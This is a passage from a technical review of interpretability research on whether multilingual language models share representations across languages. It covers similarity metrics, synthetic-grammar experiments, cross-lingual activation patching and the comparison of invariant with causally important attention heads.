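In the last quarter of the network, English states predicted the neighbours of Italian states better than the reverse. Around the middle, where the imbalance was lowest, each predicted the other's neighbours equally well. This result does not settle whether the middle layers are neutral or English, because it would also occur if the model had fully converted the Italian sentences into an English form.

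Novels are also an easy case, because sentences from one book share characters, places and style. Both versions of a sentence could have neighbours from the same book without any finer agreement. Shuffling pairs across the whole collection doesn't rule this out, because it mixes the books too. Shuffling only within each book would raise the baseline to the level of agreement that comes from the book alone.

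### Languages built to share their grammar

Natural translations share names, numbers, topics and roughly their length, and nobody can remove all of these at once. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using invented languages. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. At each of four levels, rules expand every symbol into two, so the finished sentence has 16 tokens. Every symbol has four possible expansions.

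Two languages share the rules at the upper levels of the tree but have different rules and symbols below them. To create a translation pair, the researchers generate the upper part once, as the content, and then complete it separately in each language. The two versions have no tokens in common, and all sentences are the same length, so neither shared tokens nor length can make the states similar.

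Because the researchers know the grammar, they can work out the best possible way to predict the next token. This method, belief propagation, has two stages:

1. Going up the tree, it infers from the tokens so far which symbols probably produced them, then which symbols produced those, and so on to the top.
2. Going down again, it works out which symbols probably come next at each level, until it reaches the next token.

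If a network performs these steps in successive layers, its first and last layers use language-specific rules and its middle layers use shared ones. Similarity between translations should therefore peak in the middle layers, but it should not be perfect there, because the network has to keep the lower symbols to convert back to a specific language.

Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages had roughly the predicted curves for both information imbalance and mKNN. Similarity increased with the number of levels the languages shared and with the amount of training data. Doshi and colleagues explain the effect of training data by noting that models learn the lower rules first and have nothing in common until they learn the shared ones.

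Whether similarity peaks in the middle layers depends on the training data. In most experiments, a tenth of the lower subtrees in the training sentences came from the other language, to imitate how real text mixes languages (code-switching). Without this mixing, the networks learned a shortcut that skips the gradual way down, and similarity peaked just before the last layer. The shortcut requires every tree to have the same shape. For grammars whose trees vary in shape, as those of natural languages do, similarity was again highest at intermediate layers.

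Doshi and colleagues trained pairs of networks separately, each network on only one of the two languages. Translations had a similar curve across the two networks, which can't have a common space because neither saw the other's language. A peak in the middle layers, which others have interpreted as a sign that a model brings its languages together, can therefore arise just because the two languages have a similar hierarchy and require the same kind of computation.

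### The same shape in different coordinates

Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity from alignment of coordinates. Coordinates are aligned when both languages store shared information along the same directions. (Other papers, including most of those on the Platonic hypothesis, use "alignment" to mean similarity.) The four sentences with rotated states have perfect similarity and no alignment. A probe that learned to read the topic from the first coordinate of the English states would classify only half of the Finnish states correctly, no better than guessing.

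To measure alignment in the artificial languages, the researchers trained linear probes on one language to identify symbols from the lowest shared level, then tested them on the other language without retraining. When networks were trained without mixed sentences, the probes never transferred well, however much data the networks received, although the networks' states were similar across languages. With mixed sentences, the probes transferred once there was enough data. The amount needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing, with a rate of 1% requiring about ten times as much data as 10%, so transfer depended on the number of mixed examples a network had seen.

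This suggests that a model of natural languages could need very little mixing if its training text is large enough. Names, digits and borrowed words might also help, since they appear in both languages with the same tokens, which never happens in the artificial languages. That may be one reason why translation pairs made so little difference to Leino and Tiedemann's English–Finnish models, which probably had some alignment even without the pairs. Adding a single vector to the models' states turned English stories into Finnish ones that kept part of the content, which would be hard to explain if Finnish used entirely different directions.

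Similarity is easier to obtain than alignment but less useful for many purposes. For example, a safety classifier trained on the hidden states for English requests would work on Finnish requests only if the coordinates were aligned.

### Subtracting what the previous layer predicts

According to the theory, each layer on the way up the tree adds something more abstract but also keeps the details from earlier layers. These details are specific to one language and make translations look less similar, so removing them should reveal what the languages share. Researchers can test this prediction in ordinary language models.

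Doshi and colleagues fit a linear map from each layer's states to the next layer's, using the states at all token positions, and subtract its prediction:

$$r^{(k)} = h^{(k)} - \big(W_k h^{(k-1)} + b_k\big)$$

They call the remainder $r^{(k)}$ the layer's novelty. Suppose a state contains one number for spelling, which the layer copies, and one for content, which the layer computes non-linearly from the earlier coordinates. The linear map can predict the spelling number exactly but the content number only in part, so the novelty consists entirely of content.

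In the artificial languages, novelty was more similar across translations than the full states were in the first half of the network and at the peak. It was less similar in the later layers, where the shared content is part of what the network carries along. The researchers then tested Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B on European Parliament proceedings in English, Polish and Romanian. Novelty had a lower information imbalance than the full states in most layers. At intermediate depths, novelty was generally also more similar across translations than the full states for German and Finnish, in a third model (EuroLLM-9B) and when measured with mKNN.

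This is good support for the theory, because the effect isn't obvious in advance and the theory was not adjusted to fit these models. Another possible explanation is that a few coordinates with very large values dominate the distances, and subtracting the prediction removes them. The researchers also subtracted the previous layer's state, which would remove any large values that the layer copies unchanged. That improved similarity less consistently, so copied values are probably not the whole explanation. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before the comparison would test this explanation more directly.

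### Paraphrases overtake scrambled sentences

None of these experiments on natural languages includes a change of meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, from October 2026, comes closer to a sensitivity control. The study compares pairs of models on 750 English sentences. First both models receive the intact sentences. Then one of them receives paraphrases instead, or the original words in random order. These are the average RSA scores near the last layer:

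| What the second model receives | RSA |
|---|---|
| The same sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| Scrambled sentences | 0.22 |
| Only the content words, scrambled | 0.21 |

Rewording lowers the similarity only a little, while scrambling lowers it by more than half, even though it keeps every word. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences match the intact ones better than paraphrases do, and almost as well as the intact ones match each other. Paraphrases become the better match within the early layers, and the gap widens through the middle of the network. Results on the triplet tests of paraphrase within single models also improved with depth, but even in late layers, a distractor that shared most of its words with the original was often closer to it than the paraphrase was.

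The difference is probably due to the kind of wrong answer each test uses. Scrambling destroys grammar as well as meaning, so the lower score could partly reflect how models process text that isn't a sentence. The distractors in the triplet tests are normal sentences with a different meaning, which makes them harder to tell apart from the original.

The study also includes such changes, and most hardly affect RSA. If one model receives "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president", the similarity is almost as high as when both receive the same sentence. Changes to embedded clauses or to the order of two sentences also make little difference. Only changes such as replacing "Nobody" with "A person" have a large effect, lowering RSA from 0.43 to 0.18.

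The models may still encode who advised whom. RSA uses the distances between all the sentences in the set, most of which have different subjects. If exchanging two roles moved a state by 1 and the typical distance to other sentences were 20, the order of the distances would barely change, even if both models encoded every exchange perfectly. Comparing each sentence directly with its near miss is more sensitive to such distinctions.

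### What a high score leaves open

Some of the structure that models share has nothing to do with meaning. In the same study, the researchers replaced the content words with invented ones of matching length and letter patterns, removed all the other words, and shuffled the invented ones. When two models both received these lists of nonwords, their RSA was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words. The baseline for RSA is near zero, so the models represent these meaningless lists in a partly similar way, perhaps according to their length and spelling.

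Translations could get a high RSA score from length alone. If a state recorded only the number of words, a long English sentence and its long Finnish translation would both be close to the long sentences and far from the short ones. The RSA score would be high, and shuffling the pairs would correctly show that it was not due to chance, because translations have related lengths.

A small change to the calibration by Gröger and colleagues can address this. They recommend shuffling grouped data only within groups to keep the statistical test valid. If researchers formed the groups by topic and length, a shuffled translation would have the same topic and about the same length as the right one. Any similarity above that baseline would have to come from something more specific than topic and length.

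All four measures are unchanged by rotation, so even with better baselines they wouldn't show that one readout works for both languages. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses what its states have in common, because even if two sets of states matched perfectly in some layer, later layers might not use what made them match. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as activation patching.

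## Cross-lingual activation patching

Activation patching can show whether a model uses what its states for two languages have in common. If a state copied from a German word makes the model write the correct Chinese word, the later layers can evidently use that state, regardless of its cosine similarity to other states. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiments that later studies build on.

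### Language first, then concept

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B word-translation prompts. Each contains five translated words as examples and then a sixth word, followed by an opening quotation mark where the translation should go. The source prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the destination prompt for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers copied the state at the final quotation mark from one layer of the source run into the same layer of the destination run. The answer depended on the layer:

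| Layer patched | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese (no change) |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

These results come from 200 prompt pairs. The researchers added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all accepted translations and left out pairs of concepts whose translations shared a first token, so that one answer couldn't count as another.

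At layer 14, the patch transfers the instruction to write Italian but not yet the concept "book". The model then takes "lemon" from the French word still in the prompt and writes it in Italian. Before layer 12, the state at the quotation mark seems to hold nothing specific to the translation. The researchers checked this by patching in states from source prompts that paired random words in random languages, which didn't lower accuracy in layers 0 to 11 either.

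The order may not hold in general. The middle stage was shorter or weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, and Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order. *Language Defaults Before Content* also used patching on whole sentences in Gemma-3-4B. A patch could switch the output to English or another well-resourced Latin-script language from about layers 15 to 17, around the depth where content became transferable. For most other languages, the switch became possible at layers 22 to 24, well after content did. Italian presumably belongs to the early group, so using Khmer as the source's output language might have given a different order.

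### Patching the word itself

None of these patches makes the model write "book" in Chinese. To get that answer, Dumas and colleagues patched the word instead of the quotation mark, copying the state at the last token of the German word to the last token of the French word in layer $j$ and all later layers. They didn't patch the quotation mark, so its state still carried the instruction to write Chinese. The model then gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book" for every starting layer from 0 to 15.

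A patch that starts at layer 0 has much the same effect as typing the German word into the French prompt, so its effect doesn't show that the concept is already independent of German at that layer. Whatever the starting layer, the patch also covers layers 16 to 20, where information about the concept seems to gather at the quotation mark. The curve therefore shows when information moves from the word to the rest of the prompt, not the depth at which the word's state stops depending on its language.

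Dumas and colleagues consider two explanations for the result. The model may represent concept and language separately, in which case it needs only one decoder per output language. Or it may entangle them, so that the state represents something like "book, in German" and the model needs a separate route for each pair of languages. Ten languages would need ten decoders under the first explanation and 90 routes under the second.

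### Averaging a concept over languages

To decide between them, the researchers averaged the states for one concept over several languages. If the state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum $z_C + z_\ell$, the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language. If the two are entangled, they argue, the average mixes language-specific concepts and translation should get worse.

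They averaged the model's states for the word "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each from a prompt with a different output language, and patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The correct Chinese word was more probable than when they patched in the German state alone. The same happened in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

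Averaging also reduces random noise, so the researchers tested whether this alone explained the gain. They averaged the word's states over five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their examples, and this brought no gain. Their explanation is that when the model misinterprets a word in one language, averaging in the states from other languages can correct the error.

The main experiment has a flaw, though. Chinese is both the language of the answer and one of the five languages averaged, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to write. That could help the model even if its representations were entangled.

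The argument also assumes that averaging would ruin any entangled representation, which depends on the kind of entanglement. Consider a case with two coordinates and two languages, where the state for "lemon" is always the negative of the state for "book":

| Arrangement | "Book" from German | "Book" from Dutch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Opposite directions | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
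| Perpendicular directions | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

If German and Dutch store the concept in opposite directions, the averages for "book" and "lemon" are both (0, 0) and the concept is lost. If the directions are perpendicular, the concept survives, because a later layer that adds the two coordinates gets 1 for "book" and −1 for "lemon" whether the input is German, Dutch or the average. That layer could even be combining the outputs of separate German-to-Chinese and Dutch-to-Chinese routes, as the second explanation proposes. Routes that ignore weak signals would fail on the average, so the result counts against many forms of entanglement. But it is better evidence that the model reads the concept in the same way across languages than that it stores the concept along the same direction.

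Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the model could write a whole definition from an averaged state. They used prompts that list words with their definitions, and replaced the state of the last word with an average for another concept. A separate sentence-similarity model then compared the model's definition with reference definitions. Definitions written from averaged states scored about as well as those the model wrote when prompted with the word itself, or slightly better. Scores were similar whether the averaged states came from translation prompts or definition prompts. For English and French definitions, none of the averaged states came from the language of the definition, so this experiment avoids the flaw with Chinese.

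### What the gains consist of

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied the method to 26 pretraining checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model that covers mostly European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns, with human translations, and English, Russian or Chinese as the output language. They excluded English and both languages of the destination prompt from their averages, which still left 42 language pairs when the output was English. When the output was Chinese, the averages included Cantonese, which is similar enough to Chinese that EuroLLM translates it fairly well without having trained on it.

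When scoring, they also compared whole words instead of first tokens, because words such as "organ" and "organizer" can share a first token. They let the model generate up to five tokens for this.

For most language pairs and at most checkpoints, patching in a state averaged over many languages produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation of the same concept did. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early in training. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion of four trillion tokens, or about 1% of training. However, the early comparison is easier to pass because the model often copied the input word at that stage instead of translating it, and an averaged state contains no single word to copy. Some of the early advantage may therefore come from reduced copying.

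As a control, the researchers replaced the average with the state from an English copying prompt, which asks the model to repeat a word such as "curtain". EuroLLM's training data contained far more English than any other language, so these states should be of good quality. When the output was English, they worked best at first, though the averages did almost as well. For Russian and Chinese output, the English states did no better than the averages and sometimes did worse.

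Native speakers then read the outputs, which changed how some gains were interpreted. The French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". In ordinary translation the model sometimes wrote "avocado", which the answer key counts as wrong, and after patching it wrote "attorney". The averaged state came from languages that use different words for the two meanings, so it carried only one of them, and the gain didn't show that the model had become better at translating French. In another case, the model copied the French "tour" in ordinary translation but wrote the expected "tower" after patching, because the average didn't include the French spelling, which is also an English word.

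The vote that Dumas and colleagues describe can pick a word sense as well as correct a misreading. This is still evidence that the averaged state carries a usable meaning. They take an increase in accuracy as support for separate representations, but accuracy can increase just because the average is less ambiguous than a single word.

The manual analysis also found partly correct answers that exact matching misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". These outnumbered completely wrong answers. A patch can thus transfer a concept's general category without the exact concept.

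### Patching between separately trained models

A multilingual model might share concepts between languages because it learned them together. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, removed that possibility by patching between models each trained on one language. Their main models each have 125 million parameters and share an architecture, but have separate vocabularies and training texts. For the nine main languages, at most 0.1% of sampled lines in the non-English training texts were in English.

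These models have no reason to store anything along the same directions, so the researchers first fitted a rotation. If the rows of $X$ are the English model's states for a set of sentences and the rows of $Y$ are the German model's states for their translations, the best rotation is

$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I}\ \|XW - Y\|_F^2 = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$$

A rotation or reflection can line up two sets of states only if the sets already have a similar shape. After rotation, the state nearest to a test sentence's state was that of its translation 88.7% of the time, averaged over 36 language pairs, compared with 0.2% without rotation.

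The next experiment patches facts from the English model into the German one. The English model reads "The capital of Japan is" while the German model reads the German for "The capital of France is". The experiment rotates the English model's state at "Japan" and substitutes it for the German model's state at "France", from a chosen layer through the last. A trial succeeds if the probability of the German word for Tokyo rises. The rotation was learned from whole sentences and is not trained further for this task.

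Patching rotated states from the English model into the French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model succeeded in 66–85% of trials. Patching in a state from the destination model's own run succeeded in 76–98%, the most one could expect. Random states with the English model's statistics succeeded about half the time. Unrotated English states succeeded less often than the random ones, so the German model can't use the English model's coordinates without rotation.

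Those rates come from the starting layer that worked best for each language. With the start fixed at layer 2, the researchers tested further relations between English and German. These are the results for the four larger sets:

| Relation | German state | Rotated English state | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
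| Country to continent | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |

A 50% success rate isn't a reliable baseline. For the continents, random states succeed only 5.3% of the time, so a success rate of 53.3% is much better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues describe the result as flipping the German model's prediction, but the measure doesn't require a flip. If the probability of Tokyo rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the trial counts as a success even if the model still answers Paris. The random control is also too weak. Suppose a rotated state encoded only that the prompt is about some country, and patching it in erased which one. Paris would become less likely and other capitals more likely, usually including Tokyo. A better control would patch in the rotated state for a third country, such as Peru, and check that the probability of Tokyo rises more with the state for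 Japan.

Even so, these results together are hard to explain if separately trained models organise their states in unrelated ways. The rotation works on new sentences, on a new task and at a different position in the text. The two models also use different tokenizers, so if the patched state does identify the country, it does so in a form that a model with a different vocabulary can use after the rotation.

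### Separability is weaker than invariance

A state is invariant across languages if it is the same for "book" in German and in Dutch. Separability requires only that one can change the concept without changing the language, and vice versa. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma et al., 2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one doesn't affect the distribution of the other. The sum $z_C + z_\ell$ of a concept part and a language part is separable, but it is invariant only if the language part is zero.

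The patching experiments support separability. Dumas and colleagues patched the word's entire state, including whatever identified the word as German. The model still wrote Chinese, so it must not have used that information to select the output language, though the state may still have contained it.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found plenty of information about the input's language at every depth of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained classifiers on averaged sentence states to distinguish about 200 languages. The average F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. In layer 8 of 16, 98–99% of parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French were closest to the average state of their own language. Martins and Dunn note that this doesn't rule out language-independent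 concepts in the same layers, and we would expect both under the sum above.

There is also direct evidence that the language component can be transferred on its own. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) identified 92 directions, out of 4,096, that carry the choice of output language in a word-translation task at layer 30. Swapping only these directions between two tasks transferred the output language in 66.7% of cases one way and 65.3% the other, while swapping all the remaining directions never did.

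Separability probably holds only approximately. Marinov and colleagues compared 28 directions that each distinguish one language from another, such as English from French, in the output vocabularies of three models. After they corrected for correlations across the vocabulary, most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Many unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, so the exceptions are more informative. These reflected similarities between the languages, so an intervention on Spanish could also affect Portuguese.

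### Patching can't tell a neutral format from an English one

If a model converted every word into the form it uses for the English word before translating it, the German, Dutch and Russian states for "book" would all contain the English form. Their average would contain it too, and patching would work just as well. The averaging result is therefore consistent with both the language-neutral and the English interpretation of the middle layers, and logit-lens evidence did not distinguish between them either.

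Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the models' representation space favours English rather than being universal. They steered four models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to the hidden states, and counted the steering as successful if the model used the topic word in a coherent sentence. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than those built from other languages, including the output language. They reason that in a universal space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

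An advantage for English states doesn't necessarily mean that the shared format is English. A model knows English best, so its English states may give a cleaner estimate of a neutral concept. The results also vary between studies. When Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese texts, words in the text's own language mostly had a larger effect than English words. In EuroLLM, states from English copying prompts had no advantage for Russian and Chinese output. Körner and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 7B, which learned other languages only from stray text in an English corpus. For English output, its English states generally worked better than states averaged across languages, and the advantage was larger than in EuroLLM. How English-like the shared format is may depend on the training data.

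Schut and colleagues also blended the states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. Accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages, but the models tended to answer in English. This is consistent with the languages sharing a representation of the fact and the models being biased toward English output. It doesn't require the shared representation to be in an English form.

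### Beyond single nouns

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Most of these experiments vary one noun in a fixed format. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts, mostly things one can draw, and noted that they hadn't tested language-specific ones such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Körner and colleagues included more abstract nouns, but patching often failed on rare ones. For French and Spanish, patching produced more wrong answers than ordinary translation did on the least frequent words.

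*Language Defaults Before Content* goes further by testing sentences and reading questions. The researchers chose items that a model handled well in one language and badly in another, then copied the last token's state from the run in the stronger language into the run in the weaker one. On reading questions that Gemma-3-4B had mostly answered wrongly, accuracy was 22% after patching at layer 16 and 71% after patching at layer 17. Patching in states from other questions gave about 26%.

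A patched state that encoded only "the answer is B" would produce the same jump as one that carried the passage's meaning, because the questions are multiple choice and the patched position comes right before the answer letter. If only the letter transferred, a state from another question would give the right letter about a quarter of the time, which matches the control result.

The sentence translations have a similar problem. When both runs translated into the same language, the matching state raised translation quality at layer 17 by 1.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale, while a state from another sentence lowered it by 2.4. The matching state may have supplied little more than the first word of the translation. None of these studies patches a relation between several concepts, such as who chased whom, from one language into another. Patching such a relation would test whether the models share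 sentence meanings as well as word meanings.

### When a patch fails

A failed patch is weak evidence that two languages don't share a representation, because the patch may have been applied at too late a layer. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used concept patching to compare bilingual models, and the patching worked only when it started in early layers. In EuroLLM, it stopped working reliably after about layer 14. By then, information from the original word has probably already spread to the rest of the prompt, so changing the word's state no longer matters.

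The patch can also be applied at the wrong position. Zhou and colleagues first patched the last token of the prompt in a single layer. Even with a state from the same model, this raised the log-probability of the new capital by only about 0.07, which multiplied its probability by about 1.07. This same-model result showed that the intervention was too weak. If they had tried only the cross-lingual version, they might have concluded that the two models had nothing in common.

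Other parts of the prompt can also retain the old information. Körner and colleagues tested patching between source and destination prompts that used the same two languages, so the patch didn't have to work across languages. Accuracy was still no better than in ordinary translation, and often lower for languages with less training data. They infer that the patch doesn't fully overwrite the original word. If the word has several tokens, for example, its earlier tokens remain in place. Later components can also compensate for an intervention, which is known as self-repair. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) lists this among the drawbacks of patching.

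A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for patched states that fall outside a model's normal range, because such states can activate processes that ordinary text never would. Zhou and colleagues had a related problem when they replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear map. Their usual measure counted the patches as successful, but the map had enlarged the states so much that the probabilities of both the old and the new capital rose, often more for the old one.

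Failed patches are hardest to interpret when the languages are similar. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, patching switched at most 12% of outputs from Nynorsk to Swedish, while 68–94% switched when the new language was English. Yet a small set of features in the same states distinguished Nynorsk from Swedish very well. The patch changed one vector at the end of a prompt that still contained five Nynorsk translations, and the model could attend to those translations again for each word it generated.

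## Whether the invariant components are the ones the model uses

Similarity tests identify the components that stay the same when the tokens change, but these may not be the components that patching shows to affect the output. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on attention heads and found that the most invariant heads were not the ones with the largest effect on the answer.

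Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. When a prompt gives examples such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. The sum of their outputs is the function vector, and adding it to a hidden state in a prompt without examples can make the model produce antonyms. Because these vectors work in many contexts, researchers often treat them as the model's representation of the relation itself.

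### Ranking the same heads twice

Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tense, and plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended English questions, open-ended French or Spanish questions, and multiple-choice English questions. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

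To find the causal heads, they broke the pattern in the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then replaced one head's output $a$ at the last token with its average output $\bar a$ over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ ("dirty") rose. The average of this rise over all corrupted prompts $\tilde p$ is the head's average indirect effect:

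$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \mathrm{mean}_{\tilde p}\big[\,P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\,\big]$$

To find the invariant heads, they used RSA to compare each head's outputs with an ideal pattern instead of a second set of states. They computed the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then compared these similarities with a matrix that contains 1 if the two prompts share a relation, whatever their format, and 0 otherwise. A head scores well if its outputs are more similar for prompts that share a relation than for prompts that don't, so a head with a constant output would fail. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

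The RSA score doesn't strictly require invariance, though. Of the pairs that share a relation, a third also share a format, and another 22% combine an English open-ended prompt with a foreign-language one. A head that grouped antonyms separately within open-ended and multiple-choice prompts would still get 55% of these pairs right. Scoring only pairs with different formats would be a stricter test.

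### Different heads in similar layers

The table shows how many heads the two rankings share. The last column is the overlap expected in the top 100 if the rankings were unrelated.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

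The zero overlaps in the top five count against the idea that the most invariant heads drive the answer. They don't show that invariance and influence exclude each other, because two random sets of five heads would also share none at least 96% of the time. In the top 100, the overlap is three to seven times the chance level, so the separation is clear only among the highest-ranked heads. Some of this overlap is probably because both kinds of head are in similar layers.

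Patching within one format might favour heads that are specific to that format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore also patched head outputs from each format into corrupted prompts in the other two, using Llama 3.1 70B. In all six combinations, the top five heads included at least one of the original causal heads and none of the invariant ones. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.12 to 0.41 when the corrupted prompt was open-ended, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 when it was multiple choice, so the two multiple-choice rankings depend on very small differences.

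The causal heads' outputs depended heavily on the prompt format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors mostly grouped by relation, though they retained some information about the format.

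Heads that affect the output would be expected to behave differently between formats, since the model has to write a word in one format and a letter in the other. But when the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was a word, the function vectors still grouped by format. The two formats may still have needed different computations, because in multiple choice the model could copy an answer from the list instead of producing one.

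### Steering the answer to "salty"

The researchers next tested what each kind of vector does when added to a hidden state. They wrote prompts with three antonym pairs, then two English–French translation pairs, then a new word such as "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points, after they added an antonym vector from each format.

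| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" presumably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector thus carried over both the antonym relation and the language of its source prompts, and the multiple-choice version mainly carried over a punctuation mark. The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time.

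Across all seven relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost much of that effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. The example makes concept vectors look somewhat better than they otherwise would, because the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the steering strength that maximised the average effect across formats. They also used the same strength for both kinds of vector in each model, so concept vectors may have smaller effects partly because they are shorter.

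Their measure of consistency has a related problem. They compared the model's next-token probabilities after steering with vectors from matching and non-matching formats, and found a smaller KL divergence for concept vectors. But a vector that did nothing would have a divergence of zero, since it would leave the probabilities unchanged in both cases. Comparing vectors with equally strong effects would avoid this.

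A variant of the experiment gives better evidence that concept vectors are independent of language. The prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish–English translations and ended with "vivo" (alive). Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym "muerto", so they strengthened the relation while the prompt determined the output language. But without examples in the prompt, concept vectors had almost no effect, while function vectors could make the model perform the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can only amplify a relation that the prompt already contains.

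### The four combinations

A component can pass or fail each test, which gives four combinations:

| | Changes the output | No measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Invariant** | The model can use information that survives the change of format | The information is present in a stable form, but the model may not use it |
| **Not invariant** | The component matters, but what it carries depends at least partly on the format | This component gives no evidence of an invariant representation, but another might |

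When an invariant component changes the output, researchers should still look at the model's actual answers to see what the component does. *The imposters among us*, a forum post, describes vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for the task of moving forward by $k$ months. Vectors from prompts that used only four different months were almost identical when extracted from separate halves of the prompts (cosine similarity above 0.99), and even the worst set raised average accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26. But in 95% of cases that set made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever $k$ was. This is correct or nearly correct when $k$ is 0, 1 or 11, which raised the average. The result covers one small model and one type of task.

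The model may still use an invariant component that shows no measured effect, because the intervention may have been too narrow. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes could identify the task with 100% accuracy, yet patching a single token position never transferred it. Patching several positions together transferred it in 96% of cases. Patching single heads has the same weakness. If the model's answer changed only when three heads were restored together, restoring any one of them would have no effect.

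The invariance and causal-effect rankings also measure different things. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a head could arrange its outputs perfectly by relation while adding almost nothing to the hidden state. That head would rank first for invariance and near the bottom for causal effect. The difference is real, but it doesn't mean that the model has a separate system for abstract concepts.

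The researchers' concept heads fall into different cells of the table depending on the intervention, because steering them had a notable effect and patching them did not. Steering shows that later layers can respond to the heads' amplified outputs, but not that the model normally needs them. Testing whether it does requires a third intervention, removing the heads.

### Removing the invariant heads

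Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, members of the same group, did this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (September 2026). They gave 17 models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". They ranked the attention heads once by causal effect and once by invariance, both across English words, German words and symbols and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting from the top of each ranking.

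Removing the invariant heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones in all 17 models. On average, the extra loss peaked at 20.7 percentage points, with 19.5% of heads removed. For the causal heads, it peaked at 42.6 points, with only 12.5% removed. The researchers estimated causal effects on open-ended prompts but tested removal on multiple-choice ones, so some heads evidently matter in both formats.

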